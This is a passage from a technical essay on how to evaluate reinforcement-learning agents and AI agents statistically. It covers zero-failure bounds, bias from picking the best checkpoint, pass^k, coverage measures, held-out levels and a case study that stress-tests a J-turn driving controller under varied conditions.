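$$X_{n+1} = \big(1 + \xi_n (r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\big)\, X_n,$$

where $r_{1,n}$ and $r_{0,n}$ are the scores of the new and the old policy and $\xi_n$, between 0 and 1, is the stake, which may depend on earlier results only. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the bet is not favourable and the capital does not grow on average. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then says that it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can stop as soon as it does, and declare the new policy better with a 5% error rate.

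The same bet can test one agent against a tolerable failure rate $p_0$. After each episode, the tester multiplies the capital by $1 + \lambda(p_0 - c)$, where $c$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and may look at the result at any time. At the highest allowed stake, $\lambda = 1/(1-p_0)$, the capital after $N$ episodes without a failure is $(1-p_0)^{-N}$. It reaches 20 exactly when $(1-p_0)^N$ falls to 0.05, which is the zero-failure bound, but a single failure reduces it to zero. If the tester halves the stake, a failure only halves the capital. For $p_0 = 5\%$, 27 further successes then make up for a failure, but a run with no failures takes 116 episodes to reach 20 instead of 59.

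On robot data with partial credit, N-SCORE needed 598 simulated trials, compared with 1,280 for STEP, which used only success and failure, and 2,000 in the fixed plan. Snyder and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning policies by their returns. Telling apart policies trained with PPO and another algorithm, DDPG, took eight episodes per policy on the half-cheetah and 267 on an inverted pendulum. On the pendulum, policies from two other algorithms both earned the maximum return every time, so no number of episodes could separate them. These results rank trained policies, but ranking the algorithms would take many training runs, for the reasons in the previous section.

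### Choosing the best of many checkpoints

Training usually produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the agent saved at different times. Developers test them all and keep the best. Suppose there are 20 checkpoints and each truly fails in 3% of episodes. The probability that a given checkpoint completes 100 episodes without a failure is 4.8%. If each checkpoint is tested on its own 100 seeds, the chance that at least one has no failures is 62%. The developer then reports an upper limit of 2.95% on that checkpoint's failure rate, which is wrong because the true rate is 3%.

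Vincent and colleagues show that if each limit holds with probability $1-\delta$, the limit for the best of $m$ policies may hold with probability only $(1-\delta)^m$. They had a simulated robot hand turn an egg of uncertain density and friction, chose the best of 20 plans by value at risk over 30 episodes, and repeated this 500 times. The uncorrected limit was too low more often than the permitted 20%. The guarantee held once they reduced each plan's error rate to $1-(1-\delta)^{1/m}$, here about 1.1%. By the formula for value at risk, this correction replaces the 24th lowest of the 30 costs with the 27th.

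That correction assumes fresh seeds for every candidate. If all checkpoints run on the same seeds, their results are no longer independent, and the tester should use the slightly stricter $\delta/m$. For 20 checkpoints at 95% overall, each gets an error rate of 0.25%, and a clean record over 100 episodes gives a limit of 5.8%. The number of episodes needed grows only with the logarithm of $m$, so restoring the original limit takes twice as many episodes for 20 checkpoints and a little over three times as many for 1,000. It is often easier to pick the winner by any method and then test it on 100 new seeds, where the ordinary limit of 2.95% applies.

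Reusing one seed list for months causes the same problem more slowly. A developer tests on seeds 1 to 100, studies the failures, adjusts the training and tests again. Each round selects for agents that do well on those hundred scenarios, and eventually one may pass them all while failing elsewhere as often as before. This is hard to correct for with a formula because nobody has counted how many versions the developer rejected using the list. A fixed list is still good for comparing versions and checking that an old failure hasn't come back. For the limit on $p$, the tester needs seeds drawn after the last change to the agent, and new ones once those results have influenced another change.

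### Episodes that are not independent

If a tester runs a deterministic CartPole agent 20 times from each of five starting positions and no episode fails, the hundred episodes contain only five independent results. The upper limit on the failure rate $p$ is then 45%, rather than the 2.95% that a hundred independent episodes would give.

If the agent acts with some randomness, repeats add information but reduce only the evaluation noise, as in the XLand-MiniGrid study. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs on each of 20 tasks, with the tasks' success probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average success rate was 48.25%. Treating all 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct standard error for new tasks was 7.3 points, 2.93 times as large.

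The simplest remedy is to run one episode per scenario. If repeats are unavoidable, the tester can count a scenario as failed when any of its runs fails, and apply the binomial limit to the number of scenarios. This is conservative, because a scenario is at least as likely to produce a failure in several runs as in one. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran language models 20 times on each of 507 office tasks. They computed their intervals by resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's 20 runs together.

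Episodes can also affect one another. A robot's motors warm up over a morning of trials, and an object stays where the last attempt left it. A tester can reset everything between episodes and shuffle the order in which two policies run, so that slow drift doesn't favour either. When a reset is impossible, it is safer to treat a whole session as one observation.

### Succeeding every time

Someone who uses an agent every day wants it to work every time. If it succeeds with probability $s$ on each run, and the runs are independent, it succeeds on all of $k$ runs with probability $s^k$. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the probability of eight successes in a row is only $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. The zero-failure bound uses the same formula with $s = 1-p$, so 1,000 episodes without a failure do not rule out an agent with only a 5% chance of getting through the next 1,000.

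Researchers now often score language-model agents this way, and call the measure pass^k. By contrast, pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. It suits problems where someone can check the answers and keep a good one, but it is a poor measure of an agent that changes bookings or pays refunds, because a failed attempt has already done its damage. Many papers still report only the single-attempt success rate, often from one run, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026).

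The usual estimate of pass^$k$, the chance that $k$ runs in a row all succeed, is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, where $n$ is the number of runs and $c$ the number of successes. This is the share of all groups of $k$ runs that contain no failure. It is correct on average but can vary widely when $k$ is close to $n$. *AgentWorld* (2026) estimates pass^8 at 2.2% from eight successes in ten runs, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row will be satisfied. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% satisfies eight users in a row 17% of the time. The estimate would have been 20% with nine successes and 100% with ten, so ten runs are too few to estimate pass^8 reliably.

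Raising the simpler estimate $c/n$ to the power $k$ avoids these jumps, but Milletarì and Kundu show that the result is too high on average. They also advise computing pass^k for each task before averaging. Two agents with the same 90% average success rate can have very different pass^8 values. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 43%, while one that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth has a pass^8 of 90%.

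The results of Li and colleagues, whose tasks include changing reservations and updating insurance claims, show this difference clearly. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and on all 20 attempts in 47.5% of tasks. If it had been equally reliable on every task, it would have succeeded on all 20 attempts in only 0.03% of tasks, so its failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Kimi-K3 did only somewhat worse on single attempts, at 57.4%, but succeeded on all 20 in just 17.6% of tasks. Many more of its failures were due to chance, so a user who saw it complete a task once would have much less reason to expect it to do so every time.

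Twenty episodes are a small sample for any one task. Even if an agent succeeds in all 20, its failure rate could be as high as 13.9% by the zero-failure bound.

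## How much of the range of situations the seeds reach

A limit on the failure probability $p$ applies to the test distribution as a whole, so the failures could all be in one kind of situation. Suppose a driving simulator produces fog in 1% of its scenarios, and the agent crashes in every foggy scenario and in no others. The chance that 100 seeds all miss the fog is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. The 100 episodes would then contain no failures and support a limit of 2.95%. That limit is correct, since $p$ is 1%, even though the agent can't drive in fog.

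A limit on $p$ also limits the failure rate in any region that comes up often. If a region holds a share $w$ of the probability and the agent fails there at rate $r$, then $p$ is at least $wr$, so $r$ is at most $p/w$. With $p$ below 2.95%, the agent fails in less than 5.9% of episodes in a region that holds half the probability, and in less than 29.5% in a region that holds a tenth. In a region that holds less than 2.95%, the agent could still fail in every episode.

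Testing with more seeds covers more kinds of scenario, but coverage grows slowly. If a tester divides the scenarios into 100 equally likely kinds and each seed produces one scenario, 100 seeds miss about 37 kinds on average. Covering every kind takes about 519 seeds on average.

Extent is how much of the range of possible situations the tests have reached, regardless of how likely each situation is. In Gymnasium's CartPole, the cart's position and the pole's angle both start within ±0.05, while the failure limits are ±2.4 units and ±0.2095 radians (12°). On a chart of position against angle, the starting region has an area of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the region inside the failure limits has an area of 4.8 × 0.419 = 2.01. The calculation leaves out the two velocities because they have no failure limits. Every episode therefore starts in the same 0.5% of the area, whether the tester uses a hundred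 seeds or a million. Widening the reset bounds to ±0.2 raises the share to 8%. It can't go much higher this way, because the same bounds apply to all four variables and the pole could start beyond its limit.

### States that a good agent never visits

After the starting position, the agent's own actions determine which situations an episode reaches. As an agent improves, the same number of seeds gives less evidence about how it handles difficult situations. A good CartPole agent corrects every small tilt immediately, so the pole is close to upright in nearly all of the 50,000 time steps in a hundred full episodes. A clumsier agent lets the pole swing out to 8° and sometimes catches it, so its tester learns something about how it recovers.

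*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) divides states by which policies, if any, can reach them from a normal start. On-policy states are those the agent itself reaches with more than a tiny probability. Off-policy states are those it doesn't reach but some other policy could. Unreachable states are valid states of the environment that no policy can reach from that start. Ordinary testing covers only on-policy states, and the paper calls good performance on them "repetition", the weakest form of generalization.

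One test of this used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player earns points for each segment of a track the first time it crosses that segment. The game always starts from the same position. Filling in a single segment before the start cut a trained agent's reward by an order of magnitude, even though this left the player closer to finishing the level. Testers could have run the normal game indefinitely without finding this weakness, because no sequence of moves leads to that board.

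Witty and colleagues describe several ways to start an agent from a different state. The tester can override the agent with a few random actions and then return control, start it from a position that a human player reached, or start it partway through another agent's episode. However, random actions can end the episode before the agent regains control, and another agent may behave so similarly that it reaches the same states.

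Their agents were deep Q-networks, an early type of deep reinforcement learning agent. Later, *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained agents on 40 starting states of a grid world and tested them on new ones. Some of the new states were reachable from the training starts, and others had a layout that never occurred in training. Agents that learned from a more varied store of past experience did better on both kinds. Training scores were about the same, so a test on the familiar starts would not have revealed the difference.

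### The number of combinations

Scenarios usually have more variables than CartPole's four. In Mazouni and Gotlieb's test problems, a scenario for a two-legged walking robot has 15 variables, and one for the driving simulator CARLA has 406. Ten levels on each of 15 variables make $10^{15}$ combinations, which would take more than 31,000 years to run at a thousand episodes per second.

A common way to report coverage is to count how many levels of each variable the tests have included. Random testing does very well by this standard. For 15 independent variables with ten equally likely levels each, the next table gives the average share of levels, or of combinations of levels, that appear in at least one episode.

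| Episodes | Single levels | Pairs | Triples | All 15 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.997% | 63% | 9.5% | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.996% | 63% | 1 in 1 trillion |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 99.995% | 1 in 100 billion |

Tests can therefore cover every level of every variable but include almost none of the combinations. This matters more when it takes more variables to cause a failure. If the agent fails whenever the road is wet and the sun is low, a thousand random episodes will almost certainly include that pair. If five variables must each be at one particular level, the combination comes up on average once in 100,000 episodes, and a thousand episodes have only a 1% chance of including it.

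### How evenly the tests are spread

Geometric measures treat each scenario as a point in space and describe how well the tested points fill it. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe two that testers of safety-critical systems have used. Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball that contains no test:

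$$\text{dispersion} = \max_{x}\ \min_{i}\ d(x, x_i),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two scenarios and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the tested ones. In other words, it is the distance from the most isolated scenario to its nearest test.

Star discrepancy measures whether each part of the space has its fair share of the tests. Dang and Nahhal, in *Randomized Simulation of Hybrid Systems For Circuit Validation*, define it using boxes $J$ that all share the lowest corner of the full space $B$:

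$$D^* = \sup_{J}\ \left|\frac{\text{tests in } J}{N} - \frac{\text{volume of } J}{\text{volume of } B}\right|.$$

They take $1 - D^*$ as the coverage, so a value near 1 means that the tests are evenly spread.

An example with one variable shows how dispersion and star discrepancy differ. Suppose wind strength runs from 0 to 1 and the tester runs ten episodes, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Both measures are 0.05. The tester then adds 90 episodes at exactly 0.5. The dispersion stays the same because the largest gap is as wide as before. The star discrepancy rises to 0.45 because values below 0.5 make up half the range but now account for only 5% of the tests.

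The better measure depends on the purpose of the test. *Open Loop Hyperparameter Optimization and Determinantal Point Processes* (2017) points out that star discrepancy limits the error of an average over the points (the Koksma-Hlawka inequality), and argues that dispersion suits a search for the best point. By the same reasoning, dispersion suits checking whether a cluster of failures could lie between the tests.

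Neither measure works well with many variables. The balls around the tests have to fill the whole space, so the dispersion cannot fall below a certain value. In a 15-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, any set of 1,000 tests leaves some scenario at least 0.67 away from the nearest test, and with a million tests that distance is still at least 0.42. Star discrepancy is also slow to compute. Dang and Nahhal cite one of the fastest known algorithms, whose running time grows as $N^{1+d/2}$ for $N$ tests and $d$ variables. For 1,000 tests and 15 variables that is more than $10^{25}$ steps, so they calculate upper and lower bounds instead.

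Evenly spread scenarios can also lead to very similar episodes, because a good agent brings them all back to the same few states. A tester can apply the same measures to the states visited during the episodes, but according to Corso and colleagues, many states may be unreachable, so the coverage might never get near 1. One remedy they describe is to track how much each new test adds and stop when the gain becomes small. For a good CartPole agent, however, the gain becomes small almost immediately, which shows only that further ordinary episodes would be repetitive.

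Other measures look at the order of states as well. MDPFuzz, the testing tool that Mazouni and Gotlieb re-examined, rates an episode with states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_{M-1}$ by

$$f(s_0)\, f(s_1 \mid s_0)\, f(s_2 \mid s_1) \cdots f(s_{M-1} \mid s_{M-2}).$$

Here $f$ is a probability density fitted to earlier episodes, and each factor after the first is the density of a state given the one before it. A low value means that the sequence is unfamiliar. Most values were close to either zero or infinity, probably because the formula multiplies hundreds of densities, which can be far above or below 1. Such a measure can separate new sequences from familiar ones but gives little indication of how unfamiliar a sequence is. An unfamiliar sequence may also be harmless, and using the measure to choose tests did not uncover more failures in the replication.

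### Counting the behaviours seen only once

Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey a forest and want to know how much of its wildlife they have yet to see. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought their methods to software testing. The tester sorts the runs by behaviour, for example by the path that each one takes through the program's code, and counts the behaviours that occurred exactly once. If there are $f_1$ of them in $N$ runs, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next run shows a new behaviour is

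$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{N}.$$

This works because each run in the sample can be treated as a new one and compared with the other $N-1$. Its behaviour is missing from them exactly when it occurred only once, so $f_1/N$ is the fraction of runs that showed a behaviour not seen in the others.

A page from the University of Pennsylvania, *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events*, checks the estimate on a case with a known answer. It draws 100 random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 and repeats this five times. Between 84 and 96 numbers appeared exactly once in each run, so the estimated chance of a new number on the next draw ranged from 84% to 96%. The true chance was between 90% and 91% in every run.

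Böhme applied the method to a widely used image-decoding library. In 12 hours, an automatic tester ran 63.6 million inputs without a crash and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had occurred only once, and the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million. The time since the last new path would have wrongly suggested that discoveries were speeding up, because it fell from about 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark to 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark.

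For a driving agent, a behaviour might be the order in which it brakes, changes lane and overtakes. If 12 such sequences occur exactly once in 1,000 episodes, the Good-Turing estimate is that about 1.2% of future episodes should show a new one. If the tests have found no failures and every failure would show up as a new behaviour, this is also a rough ceiling on the failure probability, but the zero-failure limit for 1,000 episodes is tighter, at 0.30%. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for judging whether the tests have covered everything the agent does.

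The simple estimate goes wrong when one episode shows many behaviours at once, as episodes often do. In an example from Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2025), a program's hundredth run enters a rarely used part of the code for the first time. The number of code blocks seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, which gives an impossible probability of 10.21 for something new. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such block. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On real programs, the median error of this estimate was one-fifth that of the original. Testers should count reinforcement learning episodes in the same way, because each one passes through many states.

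The estimate depends heavily on how finely the tester sorts the episodes. If the only categories are success and failure and the agent succeeds 100 times, no behaviour occurs exactly once. The estimate is then zero, although the failure probability could still be 2.95%. If every slightly different path counts as a new behaviour, the estimate is 100%. A failure that looks like a familiar behaviour isn't counted as new. Because the estimate is a probability under the test distribution, even a vast set of scenarios hardly affects it if their combined probability is very small.

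### A map of failures

With only two variables, testing can cover almost the whole range of situations. Mazouni and Gotlieb did this for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down on a landing pad. They used a published policy, kept the landscape fixed and varied only the initial force on the craft. The force's horizontal and vertical components could each range from −1,000 to 1,000. They tested 4 million evenly spaced forces and counted an episode as a failure if the craft crashed or flew out of view.

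About 0.5% of the episodes, or roughly 20,000, failed. One corner of the map had a dense cluster of failures, while large areas had few or none. Mazouni and Gotlieb had expected an even spread, because two methods that search for failures had done no better than random testing on this task.

At that failure rate, a tester who runs 100 random seeds has a 61% chance of finding no failures. With 5,000 seeds, the tester would find about 25, enough to estimate $p$ reasonably well but to give only a rough idea of where on the map the failures lie. If half the failures lay in a corner that made up 2% of the map, the failure rate there would be 12.5%, which matters to anyone whose starting forces come mostly from that corner.

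The map covers one landscape, and few other tasks could be mapped this way. Mapping CartPole's four starting variables at the same resolution of 2,000 values per variable would take 16 trillion episodes. Even the Lunar Lander map consists of separate points about one unit of force apart, so the tests alone can't rule out a small region of failures between them.

### From tested points to whole regions

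Testing leaves no gaps when there are few enough scenarios to test them all. If the agent and the environment are deterministic, one episode per scenario is enough. The original version of Taxi, a grid world in which the agent picks up and delivers a passenger, is small enough to test this way. Mazouni and Gotlieb enlarged the map to 18 × 13 squares to make listing every state impractical.

Engineers sometimes make a continuous problem finite by rounding. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how ACAS X, which warns pilots of an impending collision, stores its decisions in a table with a finite set of states. To keep the table manageable, the designers of the version that tells pilots to climb or descend reduced the horizontal motion of the two aircraft to one number, the time until they lose horizontal separation. Checking every entry of such a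 table is feasible, but real aircraft also encounter states between the entries, where the system interpolates.

Tests can also cover the space between points if the outcome changes slowly enough from one scenario to the next. Let $m(x)$ be the safety margin of scenario $x$, such as the smallest gap between the pole's angle and its limit during the episode. The margin is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$ if

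$$|m(x) - m(x')| \le L\, d(x, x')$$

for every pair of scenarios. Suppose that every scenario lies within a distance $r$ of some test, so that the dispersion is at most $r$. If the margin in every test is greater than $Lr$, no scenario in the region can fail.

In a version of CartPole where the agent can vary its force smoothly, suppose that only the pole's angle counts and that the smallest margin in any test is 0.13 radians. If $L$, the most the margin can change per unit change in the starting state, is 10, every possible starting state must be within 0.013 of a tested one to rule out failure. A grid with eight values for each of the four starting variables is fine enough and takes 4,096 episodes. If $L$ is 100, the grid needs 77 values per variable and about 35 million episodes. The number of episodes grows as $L^d$, where $d$ is the number of variables, so with 15 variables a tenfold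 increase in $L$ multiplies it by $10^{15}$.

Finding a valid $L$ is usually harder than running the tests. An estimate from samples can be too low, because the steepest place may lie between them. Small differences also tend to grow over an episode, and a difference that grows by 1% per step is 145 times as large after 500 steps. The standard CartPole task may have no finite $L$. The agent can only push left or right with a fixed force, so a tiny change in the starting position can reverse a push and change the rest of the episode.

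Reachability analysis takes a whole box of starting states, rather than single points, and computes a set that is certain to contain every state the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets touches the failure region, the agent is safe from every start in the box for the number of steps computed. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) checked a decision-tree policy for CartPole for all starting values between −0.05 and 0.05, the same box that the seeds sample. To make the calculation possible, it replaced the physics with a linear approximation that is accurate only while the pole stays close to upright.

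The method can also identify the starting states from which a policy meets its safety constraints, even if the policy is unsafe from others, as *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2020) does. When no single policy passes verification for the whole starting region, *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) trains several and assigns each starting state to a policy that passes from that state.

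The computed sets have to be somewhat too large to guarantee that they contain everything, and the excess can grow with each step until the sets touch the failure region even though the agent is safe. Splitting the starting box into smaller ones reduces the excess, but halving it along each of 15 variables produces 32,768 boxes. Verifying a neural network, even without its surroundings, is also NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

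*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), from an annual comparison of verification software, shows what is practical now. Four programs attempted 12 problems with neural network controllers. In one, the programs have to show that a controller with five layers of 20 neurons keeps a safe distance from the car ahead for five seconds after that car suddenly slows down. In another, they have to show that a simple model of a car, starting within a box 0.05 units wide in each direction, reaches its goal within ten seconds. Corso and colleagues considered networks with millions of weights generally too large for such methods, and Sasaki and colleagues still list very large networks as an open challenge.

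One of the four programs, CORA, first simulates random runs to look for a violation, which takes much less computation than a proof. If it finds one, it uses reachability analysis to confirm the violation. Otherwise, it tries to prove that the controller is safe. A safety proof applies to the equations used to describe the system, so a CartPole proof that assumes a frictionless track doesn't cover a cart with a sticky wheel.

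## Conditions that no seed changes

CartPole's code uses a frictionless track and the same gravity, cart and pole masses, and pole length for every seed. Even a million seeds would therefore reveal very little about how an agent performs with a different cart, and they would also miss failures caused by a sticky wheel.

Let $\varphi$ stand for everything the environment's author held fixed, with value $\varphi_0$ in the test and $\varphi_1$ in use. If $\hat p$ is the fraction of test episodes that fail, then

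$$|\hat p - p(\varphi_1)| \;\le\; |\hat p - p(\varphi_0)| + |p(\varphi_0) - p(\varphi_1)|.$$

More episodes shrink the first term on the right but not the second. Suppose a driving agent completes 1,000 episodes on dry roads without a failure, but a tenth of its trips in use are on wet roads. The test puts an upper bound of 0.30% on its failure rate on dry roads, but its overall failure rate could still be as high as 10.3%. After a million dry-road episodes without a failure, the overall rate could still be as high as 10.0%.

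Extra seeds therefore do nothing to support the second premise, that the agent will meet the test distribution in use.

### Atari games and sticky actions

The Arcade Learning Environment lets researchers test agents on Atari 2600 games. The original console had no source of random numbers, and in almost all the games the same sequence of actions always leads to the same outcome. In those games, an agent that always acts the same way on the same screen plays an identical game on every seed, so a hundred episodes provide no more information than one.

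*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) showed how well a program can score under these conditions by memorizing moves. The program, called the Brute, records the games it has played, repeats the best one so far, and occasionally tries a random action in case it leads to a higher score. It averaged 6,909 points in Asterix, compared with 3,501 for a deep Q-network, and 1,432 in Space Invaders, compared with 673 for the network. It did worse than the network in the other three games tested.

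A repeat of the experiment added "sticky actions". At each step, the environment had a 25% chance of ignoring the agent's choice and repeating the previous action. The Brute's average scores fell to 308 in Asterix and 148 in Space Invaders, while the deep Q-network's barely changed (3,123 and 687).

Other researchers had tried to prevent memorization by varying the start, such as by making the agent do nothing for a random number of steps. Machado and colleagues point out that the game is still deterministic after that, so a program like the Brute can memorize a good sequence of actions for each start. In Freeway, the idle steps have no effect. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, turned sticky actions on by default.

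Sticky actions change only the timing of the agent's moves, while the levels and enemies stay the same. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) considered such fixes superficial because the agent keeps encountering nearly identical states.

### Levels the agent has already seen

Cobbe and colleagues instead built Procgen, a set of 16 games in which the seed generates the whole level, including its layout and where enemies appear. However, the agent may have trained on the levels used to test it.

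Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the seed is a simulator's only source of noise, so the only way to separate training from testing is to use different seeds. They trained CartPole agents on various numbers of seeds and tested them on 100 others. Agents that observed the usual four state variables did as well on new seeds as on their training seeds. Agents that observed images of the cart did worse on new seeds when they had trained on only a few.

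In Procgen, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In random mazes, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found a sizeable performance gap between new and familiar mazes even after agents had trained on 20,000. In another Procgen experiment, Cobbe and colleagues gave agents the same levels in the same order in every training episode. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but tests with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing that carried over.

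Testing on held-out levels is now normal practice for Procgen. Keshari (2026) checked the code of 12 research projects for *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* and found that 11 do it. Keshari also tested agents on Heist, a maze game that gives 10 points for completing a level and nothing otherwise. The agents trained longest averaged 6.94 points on training levels, so they completed about 69% of them. They completed about 30% of new levels, while an agent that pressed buttons at random completed about 32%. Testing only on the training levels would have missed that these agents did no better than random play on new ones.

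Different seeds can produce the same level, so holding out seeds does not guarantee that the test levels are new. In *RLiD*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to choose actions from a menu and tested them on FrozenLake, a small grid of ice and holes. Of their 512 test maps, all from seeds held out of training, 226 also occurred among the training maps. The overlap was larger in a picture-based version of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where 104 of the 124 distinct test boards also occurred in training. On 1,024 Sokoban boards with no exact duplicates, five variants of the agent scored 5 to 8 percentage points lower than on the original test (one fell from 92.7% to 84.4%). The repeated boards probably explain part of this drop, although the two sets may also differ in difficulty. Testers can avoid the problem by comparing the levels and removing any test level that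 also occurs in training.

Removing exact duplicates is not enough if the remaining levels are almost the same. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for robots that follow written instructions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, objects, surroundings and goals as the training tasks, and differ only in tiny shifts of the objects' starting positions. Three models trained on demonstrations scored above 90% on this test. When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects further, two of the models failed every time beyond 0.2 units, and the third beyond about 0.4. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the robot still reached for the bottle's usual position.

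Researchers still use the standard LIBERO test, but some now add harder ones. *PAIR* (2026) reports results from 50 episodes per task, run from the official starting states, and from a second test with changed cameras, lighting and layouts. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that new episodes with the same kitchen, objects and cameras do not show that a robot can cope with different ones. For agents that control communication networks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends holding out seeds and also whole kinds of scenario, such as link failures and days of high load.

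### A J-turn controller outside its training conditions

Physical conditions such as road friction often stay constant in both training and testing. A November 2026 study of the J-turn shows how much such testing can miss. In this stunt, a car reverses at speed, spins 180° and continues in the same direction, now driving forwards.

Azdam, Doma and Arab (2025), in *ManeuverGPT Agentic Control for Safe Autonomous Stunt Maneuvers*, had language-model agents tune a J-turn controller in CARLA, revising its commands after each trial. With a sedan, 90.11% of trials ended within 10° of a half turn, compared with 70.57% with a sports coupe. These rates appear to include trials run while the agents were still tuning. For a success rate of 90% in about 100 trials, the sampling error is roughly ±6 percentage points. More trials would have narrowed it, but every trial began from the same starting condition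 on dry asphalt.

Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, then tested the controller, G-Maneuver, by varying conditions that had stayed constant during tuning. G-Maneuver divides the turn into five phases and applies one fixed command in each. Two thresholds largely determine the result: the reverse speed at which the car starts to steer, and the change of heading at which it starts to steer back. The study ran one trial for each of the 1,152 combinations of the following values.

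| What varied | Values |
|---|---|
| Weather (road friction) | Clear (0.9), cloudy (0.9), fog (0.85), rain (0.6) |
| Wait between placing the car and starting | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 seconds |
| Reverse-speed threshold | 6, 10, 14, 18 m/s |
| Heading threshold | 75°, 90°, 105° |
| Time of day | Day, night |
| Time the run continues after the turn | 0, 5, 10 seconds |

The last two rows, time of day and run length, are controls because neither should affect the turn. Acceptance was almost the same by day and by night, and across all three run lengths.

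To pass a trial, the car had to turn 180°, give or take 10°, while the controller was active. It also had to be stable when the controller handed back control, which meant that for the last half second it rotated at no more than 20° per second and slid at an angle of no more than 15° to its direction of travel.

The car completed the turn in 215 trials (18.7%), and 195 (16.9%) met both requirements. It turned less than 170° in 666 trials, including 299 in which it turned less than 30°. It turned more than 190° in 271 trials.

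No trial with a half-second wait before the start passed in any weather, while pass rates for longer waits ranged from 17.0% to 27.1%. Chandra Shekar and colleagues think the car was probably still settling on its suspension. Acceptance also varied with the weather, but didn't follow the order of road friction. It was 22.6% in rain, 20.1% in clear and cloudy weather, and 4.9% in fog. The foggy trials also started with the car rolling at 0.49 m/s, so the study can't separate the effect of fog from that of the rolling start.

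The thresholds interacted. At a reverse speed of 10 m/s, between 37.5% and 56.2% of trials passed, depending on the heading threshold. At 6 m/s, 43.8% passed with the lowest heading threshold and none with the other two. No trials passed in six of the twelve combinations of thresholds. Someone who varied one threshold at a time could easily have missed this pattern.

The study also tried to find the accepted conditions with fewer trials, using an adaptive search:

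1. Test every combination of the lowest and highest values, in all four weathers (128 trials).
2. Wherever two points along one dimension give different results, test the point halfway between them, and repeat until the change lies between neighbouring values (60 trials).
3. Test the middle of the grid in case conditions there behave differently (32 trials).
4. Test all the neighbours of every accepted point (411 trials).

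The search repeats the second and fourth steps until they add no new points. Chandra Shekar and colleagues already had the results for the whole grid, so they ran the search by looking up each outcome. It used 631 trials and found 181 of the 195 accepted points, whereas 631 points picked at random would include about 107 of them. All 14 it missed were in two combinations of thresholds with acceptance rates of 12.5% and 2.1%. The search had tried 68 points there, and all had failed. By then it had tested every value of every variable, so the simplest coverage measure was at 100%.

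The drop from 90.11% to 16.9% exaggerates the effect of physical conditions, because part of the grid varied the controller's own thresholds. A developer choosing thresholds would avoid the six combinations that never work. In the best combination, 54 of 96 trials passed. All 24 trials with the half-second wait failed, so 75% of the other 72 passed. With well-chosen thresholds, the controller therefore looks much less fragile, but still clearly less reliable than the original 90.11% suggested.

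G-Maneuver also differs from a typical reinforcement learning agent. Language models tuned a few commands and switching points, and the controller cannot adjust its steering within a phase. An agent that chooses a new action at every step might have a smaller drop in performance on a slippery road. More seeds would not reveal that drop either, since a seed can't vary the friction if the code keeps it constant.

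### A failure check that favoured the wrong setting

The third premise is that the failure check catches every failure that matters. Suppose the check misses a share $m$ of failures and never raises a false alarm. A record without failures then limits only the failures that the check can detect, and the limit on the true failure probability becomes

$$p \le \frac{p_U}{1-m},$$

where $p_U$ is the usual limit. If the check misses half of all failures, 1,000 episodes without a detected failure support a limit of 0.60% instead of 0.30%. If it misses every failure of a certain kind, the record sets no limit on that kind, however many episodes the tester runs.

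The J-turn study had two checks for success. One was the simulation software's built-in score, which counted a trial as a success if, by the end of the run, the car had turned 180°, give or take 25°, and no collision warning had appeared. This score therefore included any turning after the controller had handed back control.

A reverse speed of 18 m/s with a heading threshold of 105° did best on this score, with 54.2% of its 96 trials counted as successes. However, the controller did not complete the turn in any of them. It typically stopped turning the car at 158°, and the car then coasted round to 180°.

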